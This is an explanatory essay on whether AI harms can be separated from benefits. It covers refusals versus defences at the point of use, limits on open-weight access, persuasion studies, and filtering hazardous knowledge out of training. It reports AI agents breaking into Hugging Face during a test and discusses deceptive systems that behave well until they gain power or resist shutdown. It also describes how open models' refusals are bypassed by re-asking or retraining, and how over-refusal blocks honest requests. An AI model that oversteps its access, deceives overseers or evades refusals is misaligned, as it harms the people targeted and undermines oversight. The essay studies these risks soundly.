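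Clean AI is furthest from meeting the last condition. Stored electricity from a solar panel runs a refrigerator exactly as electricity from coal does, and a predicted protein structure is an equally complete product. But even an accurate probability is a poor replacement for finished software. The elasticity of substitution is therefore probably high in parts of science and medicine and low where customers are buying labour. If the labour is worth more than the answers, clean AI would replace the less valuable part of the market, and most of the economic loss from giving up agents would remain.

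Bengio does not rely on the substitute arriving in time. He wants companies, governments and laboratory employees to stop developing ever more capable systems, CBS News reports in a late-2026 interview, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

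## The view that harm is separated at the point of use

Bengio wants to change what companies build, whereas the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, would mostly leave the systems alone and change the conditions in which people use them. They think a model isn't safe or unsafe in itself, because the same output can be useful or harmful depending on who has it, what they do with it and how well protected the target is. They first made this argument in a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology.

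### The same email

Suppose a user asks a model for a friendly email offering a discount that ends tonight, with a space for a link. The same email can be marketing if the link leads to a shop, or phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords or money) if it leads to a copy of a bank's login page. The model never receives the page behind the link.

A fraudster can ask a model for the same marketing email with a link as an honest business, just as a poisoner can ask the same question about a toxin as everyone else, so the request gives no basis for refusing one and not the other. If 1,000 of every million such requests are for fraud, refusing 30% at random will stop about 300 fraudulent emails and 299,700 honest ones. Refusals by the model therefore can't separate the harm from the benefit, but a mail filter that checks where the link goes can block the frauds and let the marketing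 through.

Larger attacks have the same structure. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe an attacker who scans social media, picks out employees, writes to each one and then uses the passwords that employees give away. Much of this is ordinary office work, and only the attacker's software contains the plan that connects the steps.

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found something similar in hacking. GLM-5.2 is a Chinese open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters. It refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose. It refused none of ten requests to build a working attack on a browser component without stating a malicious purpose. Security researchers do such work legitimately, so the refusals depended on the purpose users stated.

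A model could judge better if it knew more about its users, such as their search history. Narayanan and Kapoor object that giving it this information breaks the principle of least privilege, by which each part of a computer system gets only the access it needs, and would expose more personal data to theft.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. Child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so models should refuse to make it. They originally listed intimate images made without the subject's consent as another exception, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model can't detect whether the subject consented. Many developers block all nude images anyway, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that is worth the loss, whereas blocking all emails would not be. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply, argues that some safety measures belong in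 the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements don't help anyone choose between them. Narayanan and Kapoor more or less concede this in their correction about nude images, since they weigh what is lost by refusing.

### What each measure removes, and who pays

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can check who its customers are and watch what they do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to be much easier than teaching a model to judge single requests, because an investigator can look at hundreds of requests from one account. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a fraudster, and a warning sign is three times as common among fraudsters as among other customers. An account with that sign has only a 0.3% chance of belonging to a fraudster, but an account with eight independent signs of the same strength has an 87% chance.

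Identity checks prevent misuse by people who would fail them or who fear prosecution, but they do little to stop a criminal using a stolen account. The developer pays for the checks, and honest customers lose some privacy and face delays. Those who can't prove their credentials, such as a student or an amateur security researcher, may lose access altogether.

Liability is harder to arrange. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers should bear some of the cost of harmful uses, since they profit from the good ones, but say the law has no way to make them do so. As a first step, they would require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. They cite the least-cost-avoider principle, which puts responsibility on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

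Penalties work best when people can trace a harm to a product. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, where Waymo had the best safety results and came out ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They contrast this with social media, where researchers still dispute which harms the algorithms caused. AI-written fraud looks more like social media, since a victim rarely knows which model wrote the email. Liability should therefore reduce the harm caused by careless companies more than the harm caused by criminals. Companies pay the penalties first and later pass the cost on to customers through prices, but the victim bears any harm that nobody can trace.

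Narayanan and Kapoor place the most emphasis on defences at the target. For example, mail filters, browser warnings and staff training defend against phishing, and checks on people who buy dangerous materials defend against biological weapons. Such defences reduce harm from every attacker, including those who use a stolen model or no AI at all, and many would be worth having anyway.

The burden of downstream defences falls mainly on the people they are meant to protect. *AI safety is not a model property* acknowledges that these defences "impose a great cost on the rest of society". Relying on them alone would give AI developers as little reason to reduce harm as the owner of an unregulated chimney has to reduce smoke. This is one reason to combine defences with liability.

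The last measure is to give defenders new capabilities first. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that it claimed could find and exploit software flaws much faster than the most skilled humans. Tripathi's *Securing Businesses in the Post-Mythos World* says the company withheld the model from the public and started Project Glasswing to secure critical software with it, alongside large technology companies. (Anthropic then released its June 2026 model in two versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.) Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reports that Z.ai likewise gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* adds that Z.ai delayed publishing the parameters while it finished safety work.

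Giving defenders early access prevents harm from the flaws they fix before attackers have an equally good tool. The developer gives up sales, other customers wait, and software makers have to make the fixes. But publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

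Whether defenders gain overall is disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor think tools that find flaws tend to favour defenders, who can search their own systems first, and they oppose restricting such tools unless that balance changes. Blank (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos*, argues that it has changed and that Mythos shifts the advantage towards attackers, at least for a time. The Firefox result supports Blank on one point. The danger there came from the delay between writing a fix and delivering it, and better tools for finding flaws do not shorten that delay.

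### How long restricted access lasts

Identity checks and early access work only until someone else offers the same capability without them. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The difference on its index of general capability was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

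In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which estimates that these models lag the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

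Other estimates are close. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind at hacking, where it matched a February 2026 model, and about six months behind overall, where it matched a December 2025 model. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research estimated a lag of 5.7 months. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind at hacking.

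The real gap may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* points out that American companies often take months to release a finished model, and Chinese developers use that time to catch up. A lag measured from public release omits those months, which defenders with early access to the model can also use. AISI also warns that its results don't predict how soon open models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

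Once someone publishes a model's parameters, the developer can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Users can also often undo its training to refuse requests. AISI got past the occasional refusals of another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, by asking again. An attacker wouldn't have to pay more to use an open model, since a full run at the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the closed models it resembled.

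How much a delay this long helps depends on how fast defenders fix flaws. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws, and defenders with early access fix half of the remaining ones every two months. If attackers get an equally capable model after four months, 250 flaws will be left, and after seven months, about 90. If fixing half takes six months instead, about 630 will be left after four months and about 445 after seven.

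Narayanan and Kapoor oppose "nonproliferation", their word for policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that if everyone depended on a few approved models, one flaw could expose all their users, as flaws in Microsoft Windows did in the 2000s. They tentatively favour promoting open models, though they accept that this would make a superintelligence harder to control. So people who agree that harm should be separated at the point of use can still disagree about who should have the most capable models.

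### When no user intends the harm

Identity checks do little about misalignment, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Liability can still give the operator a reason to be careful, though.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defences at the target work regardless of who or what is attacking. They would also limit what an AI system can do, for example by giving it few permissions, making its actions reversible and stopping it automatically when it crosses a set threshold. They wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in 2025 that controlling AI without aligning it is possible and "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

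Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to notice bad systems early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important. This argument is persuasive for systems that misbehave openly, but a system that behaved well until it had more power would pass these early trials. They regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on by examining a model's internals and using other AI systems to detect it.

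Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence depends on a prediction that AI will not become meaningfully more capable than people assisted by AI. If that is wrong, the people watching a system may not understand what it is doing. Limiting an agent's permissions also makes it less useful. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that requiring human approval for every action would destroy much of the benefit of automation, so they prefer monitoring that involves a person only when something looks wrong.

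### Whether society has time

All these measures take time to put in place. Narayanan and Kapoor think there is time, because AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and deployment takes far longer than invention. Companies have to turn a model into a product, workers have to learn to use it, and organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until their owners redesigned them around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most serious. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in use.

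Their figures for AI are from August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI. But it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, or 12 to 84 minutes per worker in a 40-hour week.

Use has probably become much heavier since then. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models process, appeared to be growing much faster than supply. This is evidence against assuming that people will keep using AI only lightly. It is weaker evidence about high-stakes work, because an agent can also use many tokens trying and failing to fix a program. A better measure would be the number of consequential decisions that hospitals, banks and power companies now leave to AI.

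Even if adoption has been slow so far, it might not stay slow. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits lie outside AI systems, in laws, habits and institutions, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design.

Attackers face fewer of those limits. A criminal group doesn't need a regulator's approval or a retrained workforce, and it can tolerate a tool that fails nine times out of ten. Axios reports that in August 2026 researchers at the company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Defenders are often the kind of institution that Narayanan and Kapoor describe as slow to change. Their example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century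 technology. Slow adoption gives society more time to prevent accidents with AI, but it also leaves old systems exposed for longer to attackers who already use AI.

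## Which AI harms are by-products and which are not

The four views often disagree because their supporters have different harms in mind. Yudkowsky and Soares write mostly about a superhuman agent that nobody can switch off, and Leike about models that lie or cheat on tests. Bengio worries about goals that a model picks up during training. Narayanan and Kapoor's favourite example is a phishing email. A mail filter can catch that email but won't stop a superhuman agent, and training a model not to lie won't stop the email either, so each camp could be right about one harm and wrong about AI in general.

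Three tests help to sort the harms:

1. Can the harm fall while performance on the tasks people want holds steady?
2. Would the customer accept the cleaned product as equivalent?
3. Does the fix keep working as capability grows?

Sulphur dioxide from coal passes all three tests. A plant with a scrubber still generates nearly as much electricity, households can't tell the difference, and a bigger plant only needs a bigger scrubber.

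For AI, the second test can detect losses that don't show up in a model's scores. A model could keep its score in maths while refusing half of a chemist's questions. Only customers with lawful aims count in this test, since a fraudster would reject any model that refused to help with fraud. The third test matters because a filter that detects a weak model's dangerous answers may not detect a stronger model's.

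Most of the answers below are judgements rather than measurements.

| Harm | Can it fall while performance holds? | Would customers accept the cleaned product? | Does the fix last as capability grows? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre emissions | Yes | Yes | Yes, if clean supply keeps up | By-product |
| Leaks of training data | Mostly | Yes | Uncertain | Probably a by-product |
| Bias from faulty data | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably a by-product |
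| Factual error | Yes, and performance may improve | Yes | Uncertain | Probably a by-product |
| Persuasion | Partly | Students yes, campaigners no | Untested | Mixed |
| Surveillance | Partly | Depends on the buyer | Doubtful | Mixed |
| Offensive cyber skill | Doubtful | Many would, but not programmers | Doubtful | Probably inseparable |
| Advanced biological design | Only outside biology | Most would, but not biologists | Doubtful | Probably inseparable |
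| Job displacement | No | Employers would not | No | Neither |
| Concentration of power | No, and better systems may increase it | Yes, from any supplier | No fix lies in the model | Neither |

### Electricity and its emissions

AI's carbon emissions are literally a by-product. According to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026), data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025 and would use 950 TWh in 2030. The agency's November outlook puts the 2030 figure at 1,000 TWh and attributes about 75% of the increase to AI-focused sites, as Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports.

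The November outlook also projects that data centres' emissions will rise by 70% by 2030, according to Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion*. If both projections start from 2025, each unit of electricity would cause about a sixth less CO2 in 2030 than in 2025. In April, the IEA expected emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes by 2035, which would be only about 2% of the power sector's total.

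The mix of fuels that powers data centres varies by region. Mint reports that by 2030 renewables should supply nearly 70% of their electricity in the European Union, while gas supplies about 60% in the United States and coal about half in China. A model gives the same answers in all three places, so these emissions easily pass the tests of performance and equivalence.

Clean supply also passes the third test, since a wind farm's emissions don't depend on what the servers are computing. Better efficiency is a less reliable fix. The IEA says the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. It also says video generation, reasoning and work by agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. A user who moved from simple questions to tasks that take 1,000 times the energy would cancel three years of tenfold gains.

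Developers nonetheless plan to build about 180 gigawatts (GW) of gas plants to power American data centres, according to *Driven by US and China, Planet-Heating Emissions From Data Centers*, an article on the progressive news site Common Dreams. Many of those plants may never open. In April, the IEA estimated that 15 to 27 GW of gas generation on data-centre sites might be running worldwide by 2030, and found that only about a fifth of the American projects it tracked had begun clearing land or building. American developers choose on-site gas mainly because connecting to the grid takes so long. But on-site gas may not be quicker, because turbines are scarce and a reliable supply requires 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre needs.

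Cost is not the main obstacle to cleaning up emissions. If they are now about 175 million tonnes a year, half the projected 350 million, removing them all from the air at the IPCC's $100 to $300 a tonne would cost $17.5 billion to $52.5 billion, or 3% to 9% of the $565 billion invested in data centres in 2025. Nobody can yet buy removal on that scale, but this is a rough upper limit on what fixing the problem should cost.

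Electricity is also getting cleaner. IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* projects that renewables and nuclear power will generate 50% of the world's electricity by 2030, up from 42%. Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026) adds that renewables alone would reach half by 2035 if governments follow their announced policies. Technology companies buy more renewable power under long-term contracts than any other corporate sector, according to slides from the IEA (2025). They have also signed contracts with existing nuclear plants, but these add no clean electricity and may only push other customers towards gas.

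### Leaks, bias and factual error

A model sometimes repeats private details from its training text. Hardly any customer wants a stranger's phone number, and a developer can delete such details before training. Exact recall in general is harder to classify, because a lawyer may want a statute word for word. Deletion is also not a permanent fix, since a more capable model might work out a private fact from several public ones.

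Bias often makes a product worse for its buyer. Changing Lanes' *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (2024), a newsletter essay, describes how Amazon trained a tool for screening job applicants on ten years of CVs. Most applicants, and most of the successful ones, had been men, and the tool learned to mark women down. Amazon wanted good employees, so a tool without that bias would have served it better.

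Some bias is harder to separate from a system's benefits. Suppose 60 of every 100 applicants from one town would repay a loan, and 40 of every 100 from another, because the second town is poorer. A lender that could predict perfectly would approve 60 from the first and 40 from the second. If the law required equal approval rates, and the lender approved 50 from each, it would turn away ten people who would have repaid and lend to ten who would not. Its accuracy would fall from 100% to 90%. Society may well think equal approval rates are worth the loss of accuracy, but the lender would not regard the two systems as equivalent.

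Buyers would pay for a model that made fewer factual errors, so reducing this harm usually improves the product. An easy way to reduce errors is to have the model decline questions it is unsure of, but this also removes some correct answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. If it declines the 25 it is least sure of, and 15 of those answers would have been wrong, its errors fall from 20 to 5, but its correct answers also fall from 80 to 70. Giving the model more knowledge or a way to check its sources avoids that loss. Errors may also become harder to find as models take on questions that few people can answer.

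### Persuasion and explanation

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in agreement with that of people who had chatted about something non-political.

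The strongest human persuaders in the study were 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, while the AI moved it by about 13. Forty-three of them then had eight hours of coaching, in which they could see what the AI would have said at any point in their past conversations. After the coaching, they moved opinion by 9.7 points, still 4.1 less than the AI.

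The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers made it match the debaters' length and speed, it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

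At first sight, this seems to make persuasion inseparable from explanation. Slowing the AI also lowered people's ratings of how much they had learned and how strong its arguments were, each by about 12 points out of 100. Someone asking for help with physics would also dislike waiting a minute and a half for each short reply.

But people are poor judges of what they have learned from a persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. Whether people thought a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false. A quiz on the facts a week later would be a much better measure of how much explanation is lost when a developer restrains persuasion.

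Accuracy, at least, looks separable from persuasiveness. The models in the study varied widely in accuracy, and removing false claims would make a model more useful for teaching. The model would still be highly persuasive, because accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. It could also mislead people using only true claims, for example by giving twenty reasons for a policy and none against it.

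Persuading differs from explaining here mostly in the choice of facts. Both require finding relevant points, putting them clearly and answering a listener's doubts. A developer probably can't remove these skills from a model and still have a good teacher, but it could train the model to give both sides of a political question unless the user asks for one. Students would readily accept such a model, but campaigners would want one-sided arguments on request, and anyone with an open-weight model could get them. The AI in the study was instructed to persuade, so the results don't show how much an AI would change people's opinions while trying to be balanced.

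Whether persuasion is a harm also depends on its purpose. In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence over the control group, and the AI raised it by about 21. A charity would presumably count that as a benefit. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so a campaign might have to keep returning to the same voters to do lasting harm.

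### Surveillance

Surveillance is a mixed case for a different reason. A shop that wants to count its visitors doesn't need to know who they are, so a camera that blurs faces would work equally well. A police force looking for a missing child needs to recognise one face in a crowd, and the same system can pick out a protester. Some governments are buying these systems to identify protesters, which is lawful under their own rules, and would reject a version that couldn't do so.

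Requiring a warrant and a record for each search can separate a surveillance system's benefits from its harms by restricting how it is used, as long as the people who run it follow the rules. Blurring faces is likely to become less effective as models get better at identifying people from their gait or habits. Language models have also removed an old limit on surveillance, which was the number of officials available to read what everyone wrote.

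### Hacking and biological design

Programmers and attackers look for the same flaws, so offensive cyber skill is hard to separate from programming, one of the largest markets for AI. In biological design, the benefits and dangers seem inseparable for fewer users. A vaccine designer may need to know which mutations would let a virus escape immunity, and someone trying to make the virus worse would want the same list. Most other customers would never notice if the model lacked this knowledge. Developers can therefore offer a model without it to accountants and novelists far more easily than to virologists, so dangerous biological knowledge looks easier to leave out of most AI services than hacking skill. How well this works in deployed models needs to be tested.

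### Jobs and power

Job displacement fits neither class, because the same effect harms some people and benefits others. Employers buy the system to save on wages, so they would have no use for a version that didn't. Economists call an effect that reaches people through prices or wages a pecuniary externality, and they treat it differently from pollution because one person's loss is often another's gain.

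Suppose an AI system does for $10,000 a year what a firm pays someone $50,000 to do. The firm and its customers gain $40,000. If the worker finds another job at $35,000, they lose $15,000. A government could tax the gain, compensate the worker in full and still leave the firm and its customers $25,000 better off. Policy can therefore separate the financial harm from the benefit, even though no engineer can remove it by changing the AI. If the worker finds no other job, they lose $50,000, which a tax on the $40,000 gain can't cover. That outcome becomes more likely if AI can also do the jobs that displaced workers would have moved to. Compensation also does little for someone who valued the work itself.

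A useful AI model could be accurate, obedient and secure and still concentrate power in the hands of its owner. Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways AI persuasion could do this. Rich companies, campaigns and states might get the best systems first. Even if everyone had equal access, the suppliers could choose which positions their models would argue for. They also describe a possible opposite effect, since cheap persuasion might help a small charity compete with a large one.

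No improvement to the model solves the problem of market concentration, and a better model may make it worse. Customers don't need the market to be concentrated, since they would be as happy with the same model from any of ten suppliers, just as a household doesn't mind which company generates its electricity. But few companies can afford to compete. The IEA notes that five technology companies now invest more than the whole world invests in producing oil and gas.

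Measures against inseparable risks can further concentrate power. When a developer gives its best hacking model only to chosen partners, it delays criminals' access, but it also decides which companies and governments get the advantage. Publishing the model would spread both the power and the ability to hack.

### Other ways to sort the harms

Changing Lanes compares AI systems with three products of industrial chemistry. Mustard gas stands for AI that is immediately recognisable as a weapon, dynamite for tools useful to both builders and attackers, and leaded petrol for useful products whose makers took too little care over side effects.

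The harm from leaded petrol was a by-product, and a substitute was already known. In 1921, Thomas Midgley of General Motors found that lead stopped petrol from igniting too early in the engine. He had already shown that ethanol did the same, but the company couldn't patent ethanol and, according to the essay, suppressed it for that reason. Leaded petrol remained standard for about fifty years, and the company didn't pay for the damage. Drivers would have accepted the cleaner fuel, so the harm could have been removed at any point in that time without losing the benefit.

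The mustard-gas category is less helpful for judging whether harms can be separated from benefits. The essay puts an automated designer of biological weapons there, along with a self-improving AI that has no respect for human life. Society loses nothing by banning the first. A company would build the second for its expected benefits, so a ban could mean giving up a great deal, and the four views disagree about how much. Doctors in the 1940s even turned nitrogen mustard, a close relative of mustard gas, into one of the first chemotherapy drugs.

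The International AI Safety Report 2026 sorts risks by cause instead, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It lists loss of control as a malfunction, alongside unreliable answers, which fits the view that misalignment is a defect. MIRI would object that a system that avoids shutdown to finish its task has not malfunctioned. Misalignment could go in either class until someone measures how removing it affects capable agents' performance on long tasks.

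It is also disputed whether the isolation that AI companions can cause is a by-product. Changing Lanes compares a companion that draws lonely people further into isolation with leaded petrol, which would make the isolation a side effect. But some customers pay for company that is always available, and would reject a version that regularly told them to see their friends.

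## Can hazardous knowledge be kept out of a model?

Most customers would not miss knowledge of dangerous biology if a developer left it out of a model. Researchers can test directly whether it can be left out by training the same model twice, once with that knowledge in the training data and once without it.

In most of the experiments, researchers choose a forget domain (the knowledge they want to remove) and a retain domain (the knowledge they want to keep). They then intervene and test the model on both, usually comparing it with an otherwise identical model that they left alone. The most informative retain domains are close to the forget domain, since removing a model's knowledge of virology would not be expected to affect its French.

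Suppose a model answers 70% of four-option multiple-choice questions correctly in both the forget domain and the retain domain. After the intervention, it answers 30% correctly in the forget domain and 69% in the retain domain. Random guessing would score 25%, so the intervention removed 40 of the model's 45 points above chance in the forget domain and one point in the retain domain.

A low score doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, though, because the model may still contain it but fail to use it. So researchers also measure how much further training it takes to restore the original score. Restoring hidden knowledge should take little training, while restoring absent knowledge should take about as much as teaching it from scratch. The difference matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can train further.

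Small models often can't pass exams even before anyone removes anything, so many studies instead measure loss, which is how badly a model predicts text. A model that knows some medicine has a lower loss on medical articles than one that knows none.

### Why unlearning proved shallow

Early work tried to remove knowledge from finished models, an approach called unlearning. In 2024, Nathaniel Li and colleagues published the WMDP benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions that specialists wrote as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge that could help someone make weapons. They also introduced RMU, an unlearning method that trains a model further so that its internal calculations turn into noise on hazardous text but change little on ordinary text.

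RMU lowers scores on the benchmark, but further training quickly restores the knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) compared several ways of removing biology from a model with 254 million parameters. After RMU, the model needed 13 million tokens of further training on biology to regain its original level, while models that had never seen the biology articles needed 85 to 92 million.

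The likely reason is that training after the fact changes how a model uses its knowledge more than it changes the knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who found that such training typically adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. It also reports that a few hundred steps of further training (updates to the model's parameters), or fewer, could consistently undo the existing safeguards for open-weight models. Some of these safeguards wore off even when nobody was trying to remove them.

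### Filtering the training data

An alternative is to keep the knowledge out from the start. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after filtering out documents related to biological threats. They used a list of keywords to flag documents. In the stricter version, they discarded every flagged document, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In the other version, they ran some of the flagged documents through a classifier and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

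The filtered models did no better than chance on WMDP's biology questions when they had to judge each answer without seeing the others. They did somewhat better when they could compare the answers, perhaps because multiple-choice questions contain clues. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original biology test. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The filtering also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards did.

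Throwing away whole documents is wasteful, however, because a history of the First World War might contain only one paragraph about infected wounds. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They chose medicine as the domain to forget and biology as a nearby domain to retain, and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. A classifier marked the medical words in each document. The stricter version of the method replaced those words with a blank and trained the model on the rest of the document.

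Rathi and Radford describe the effect as a compute slowdown. They take the filtered model's loss on medical text and work out how much computing an unfiltered model would have needed to reach the same loss. If the filtered model used an amount of computing *C*, and an unfiltered one would have needed only *C*′, then

slowdown = *C*/*C*′

For the largest models, token filtering slowed the learning of medicine more than 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. If the full training took 7,000 hours, an unfiltered model would have learned as much medicine in the first hour as the token-filtered model learned in all 7,000, and would have matched the document-filtered model after about 230 hours.

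A 7,000-fold slowdown can sound like a larger loss of ability than it is, because models improve slowly as computing grows. If loss is proportional to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is the amount of computing used in training, a 7,000-fold slowdown would raise the loss on medical text by 56%, and a 30-fold slowdown would raise it by 19%. The change still mattered in practice. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Token filtering lowered their biology scores slightly and had no visible effect on other subjects.

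Rathi and Radford separately tested how much training it takes to restore the knowledge, which the slowdown also does not measure. At 1.8 billion parameters, restoring medical knowledge took 13 times as many tokens after the stricter token filtering as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering.

### What restoration costs

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) measured how hard it is to restore a capability that data filtering has removed. Protein language models learn from chains of amino acids much as other language models learn from text, and biologists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data.

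Maiwald and colleagues scored each model by how well its predictions about mutations matched the ranking found in laboratory experiments, where 1 is a perfect match. From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered model's score on viral proteins rose by 0.196. The filtered model's score rose by 0.071, or 36% as much. On non-viral proteins, the filtered model kept 99% of the gain from scale. The 36% is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 60%, and the researchers trained only one model of each kind. The loss also varied between virus families. Retroviruses were the only family in which it was clear that the largest model had got worse, and the family that includes influenza showed almost no change.

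By the usual standard this is a good separation of the forget domain from the retain domain, but it didn't last. Restoring the lost performance took roughly $15 of computing for a model with 650 million parameters and between $47 and $79 at 3 billion. Because the cost rose with model size, it might become a real obstacle for much larger models.

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would take less than $100 of computing. They assume 10,000 steps are enough to recover the knowledge, but O'Brien and colleagues claim only that their filter withstood that many steps, so the true figure could be higher. Both groups agree, however, that computing is not the main expense. O'Brien and colleagues expect suitable text to be scarce, and note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. The $80 figure for protein models excludes the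 cost of finding data, because most viral sequences are already public. A filter on an open-weight model therefore seems to protect people mainly when the knowledge is hard to find elsewhere.

Filtering also removes a whole subject, including the knowledge needed for its good uses. These experiments remove virology while keeping the rest of biology, which is enough for most customers but not for vaccine designers.

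### Confining knowledge to removable parts

A developer could serve both groups by training one model with the knowledge and one without, at roughly twice the cost. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed a cheaper method in *Gradient Routing*. Ordinary training calculates how each parameter should change to improve the model's predictions, then changes them all. Gradient routing blocks some of those changes, depending on the text, so that text from the forget domain mostly changes a reserved set of parameters, which the developer can later delete.

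The method has an advantage when the developer hasn't found all the hazardous text. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a reserved place in the model. Afterwards, the words most closely associated with that place also included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. They call this effect absorption, in which a part of the model that specialises in a subject also tends to pick up related material that nobody labelled.

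Shilov and colleagues measured how much a model retains from unlabelled text after the parameters reserved for that kind of material are deleted. They trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish, reserved some parameters for Spanish and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the rest of the model retained only as much Spanish from the 144 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, which is less than 1% of that number. With a filter, the model would have learned from all the text the filter missed. Leakage into the remaining parameters shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

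In the Wikipedia experiment, the same approach removed more biology knowledge than a strict filter that discarded articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment, and it kept more knowledge of the last three subjects. Restoring the biology knowledge took 92 million tokens, the same as after the strict filter. The alignment tax, meaning the extra computing needed to reach the same general ability, was 5% or 6%.

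*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its models have a shared core and four small modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer can switch each module on or off, which gives 16 combinations. Using about as much computing as one ordinary training run, the method came close to matching five separately trained models, four filtered to keep one subject each and one filtered to keep none. A virologist could use the model with the virology module on, and everyone else could use it with the module off. The separation would then depend on controlling access, as Narayanan and Kapoor prefer, but users without access would have a model that lacked the knowledge, rather than one that had it and refused to share it.

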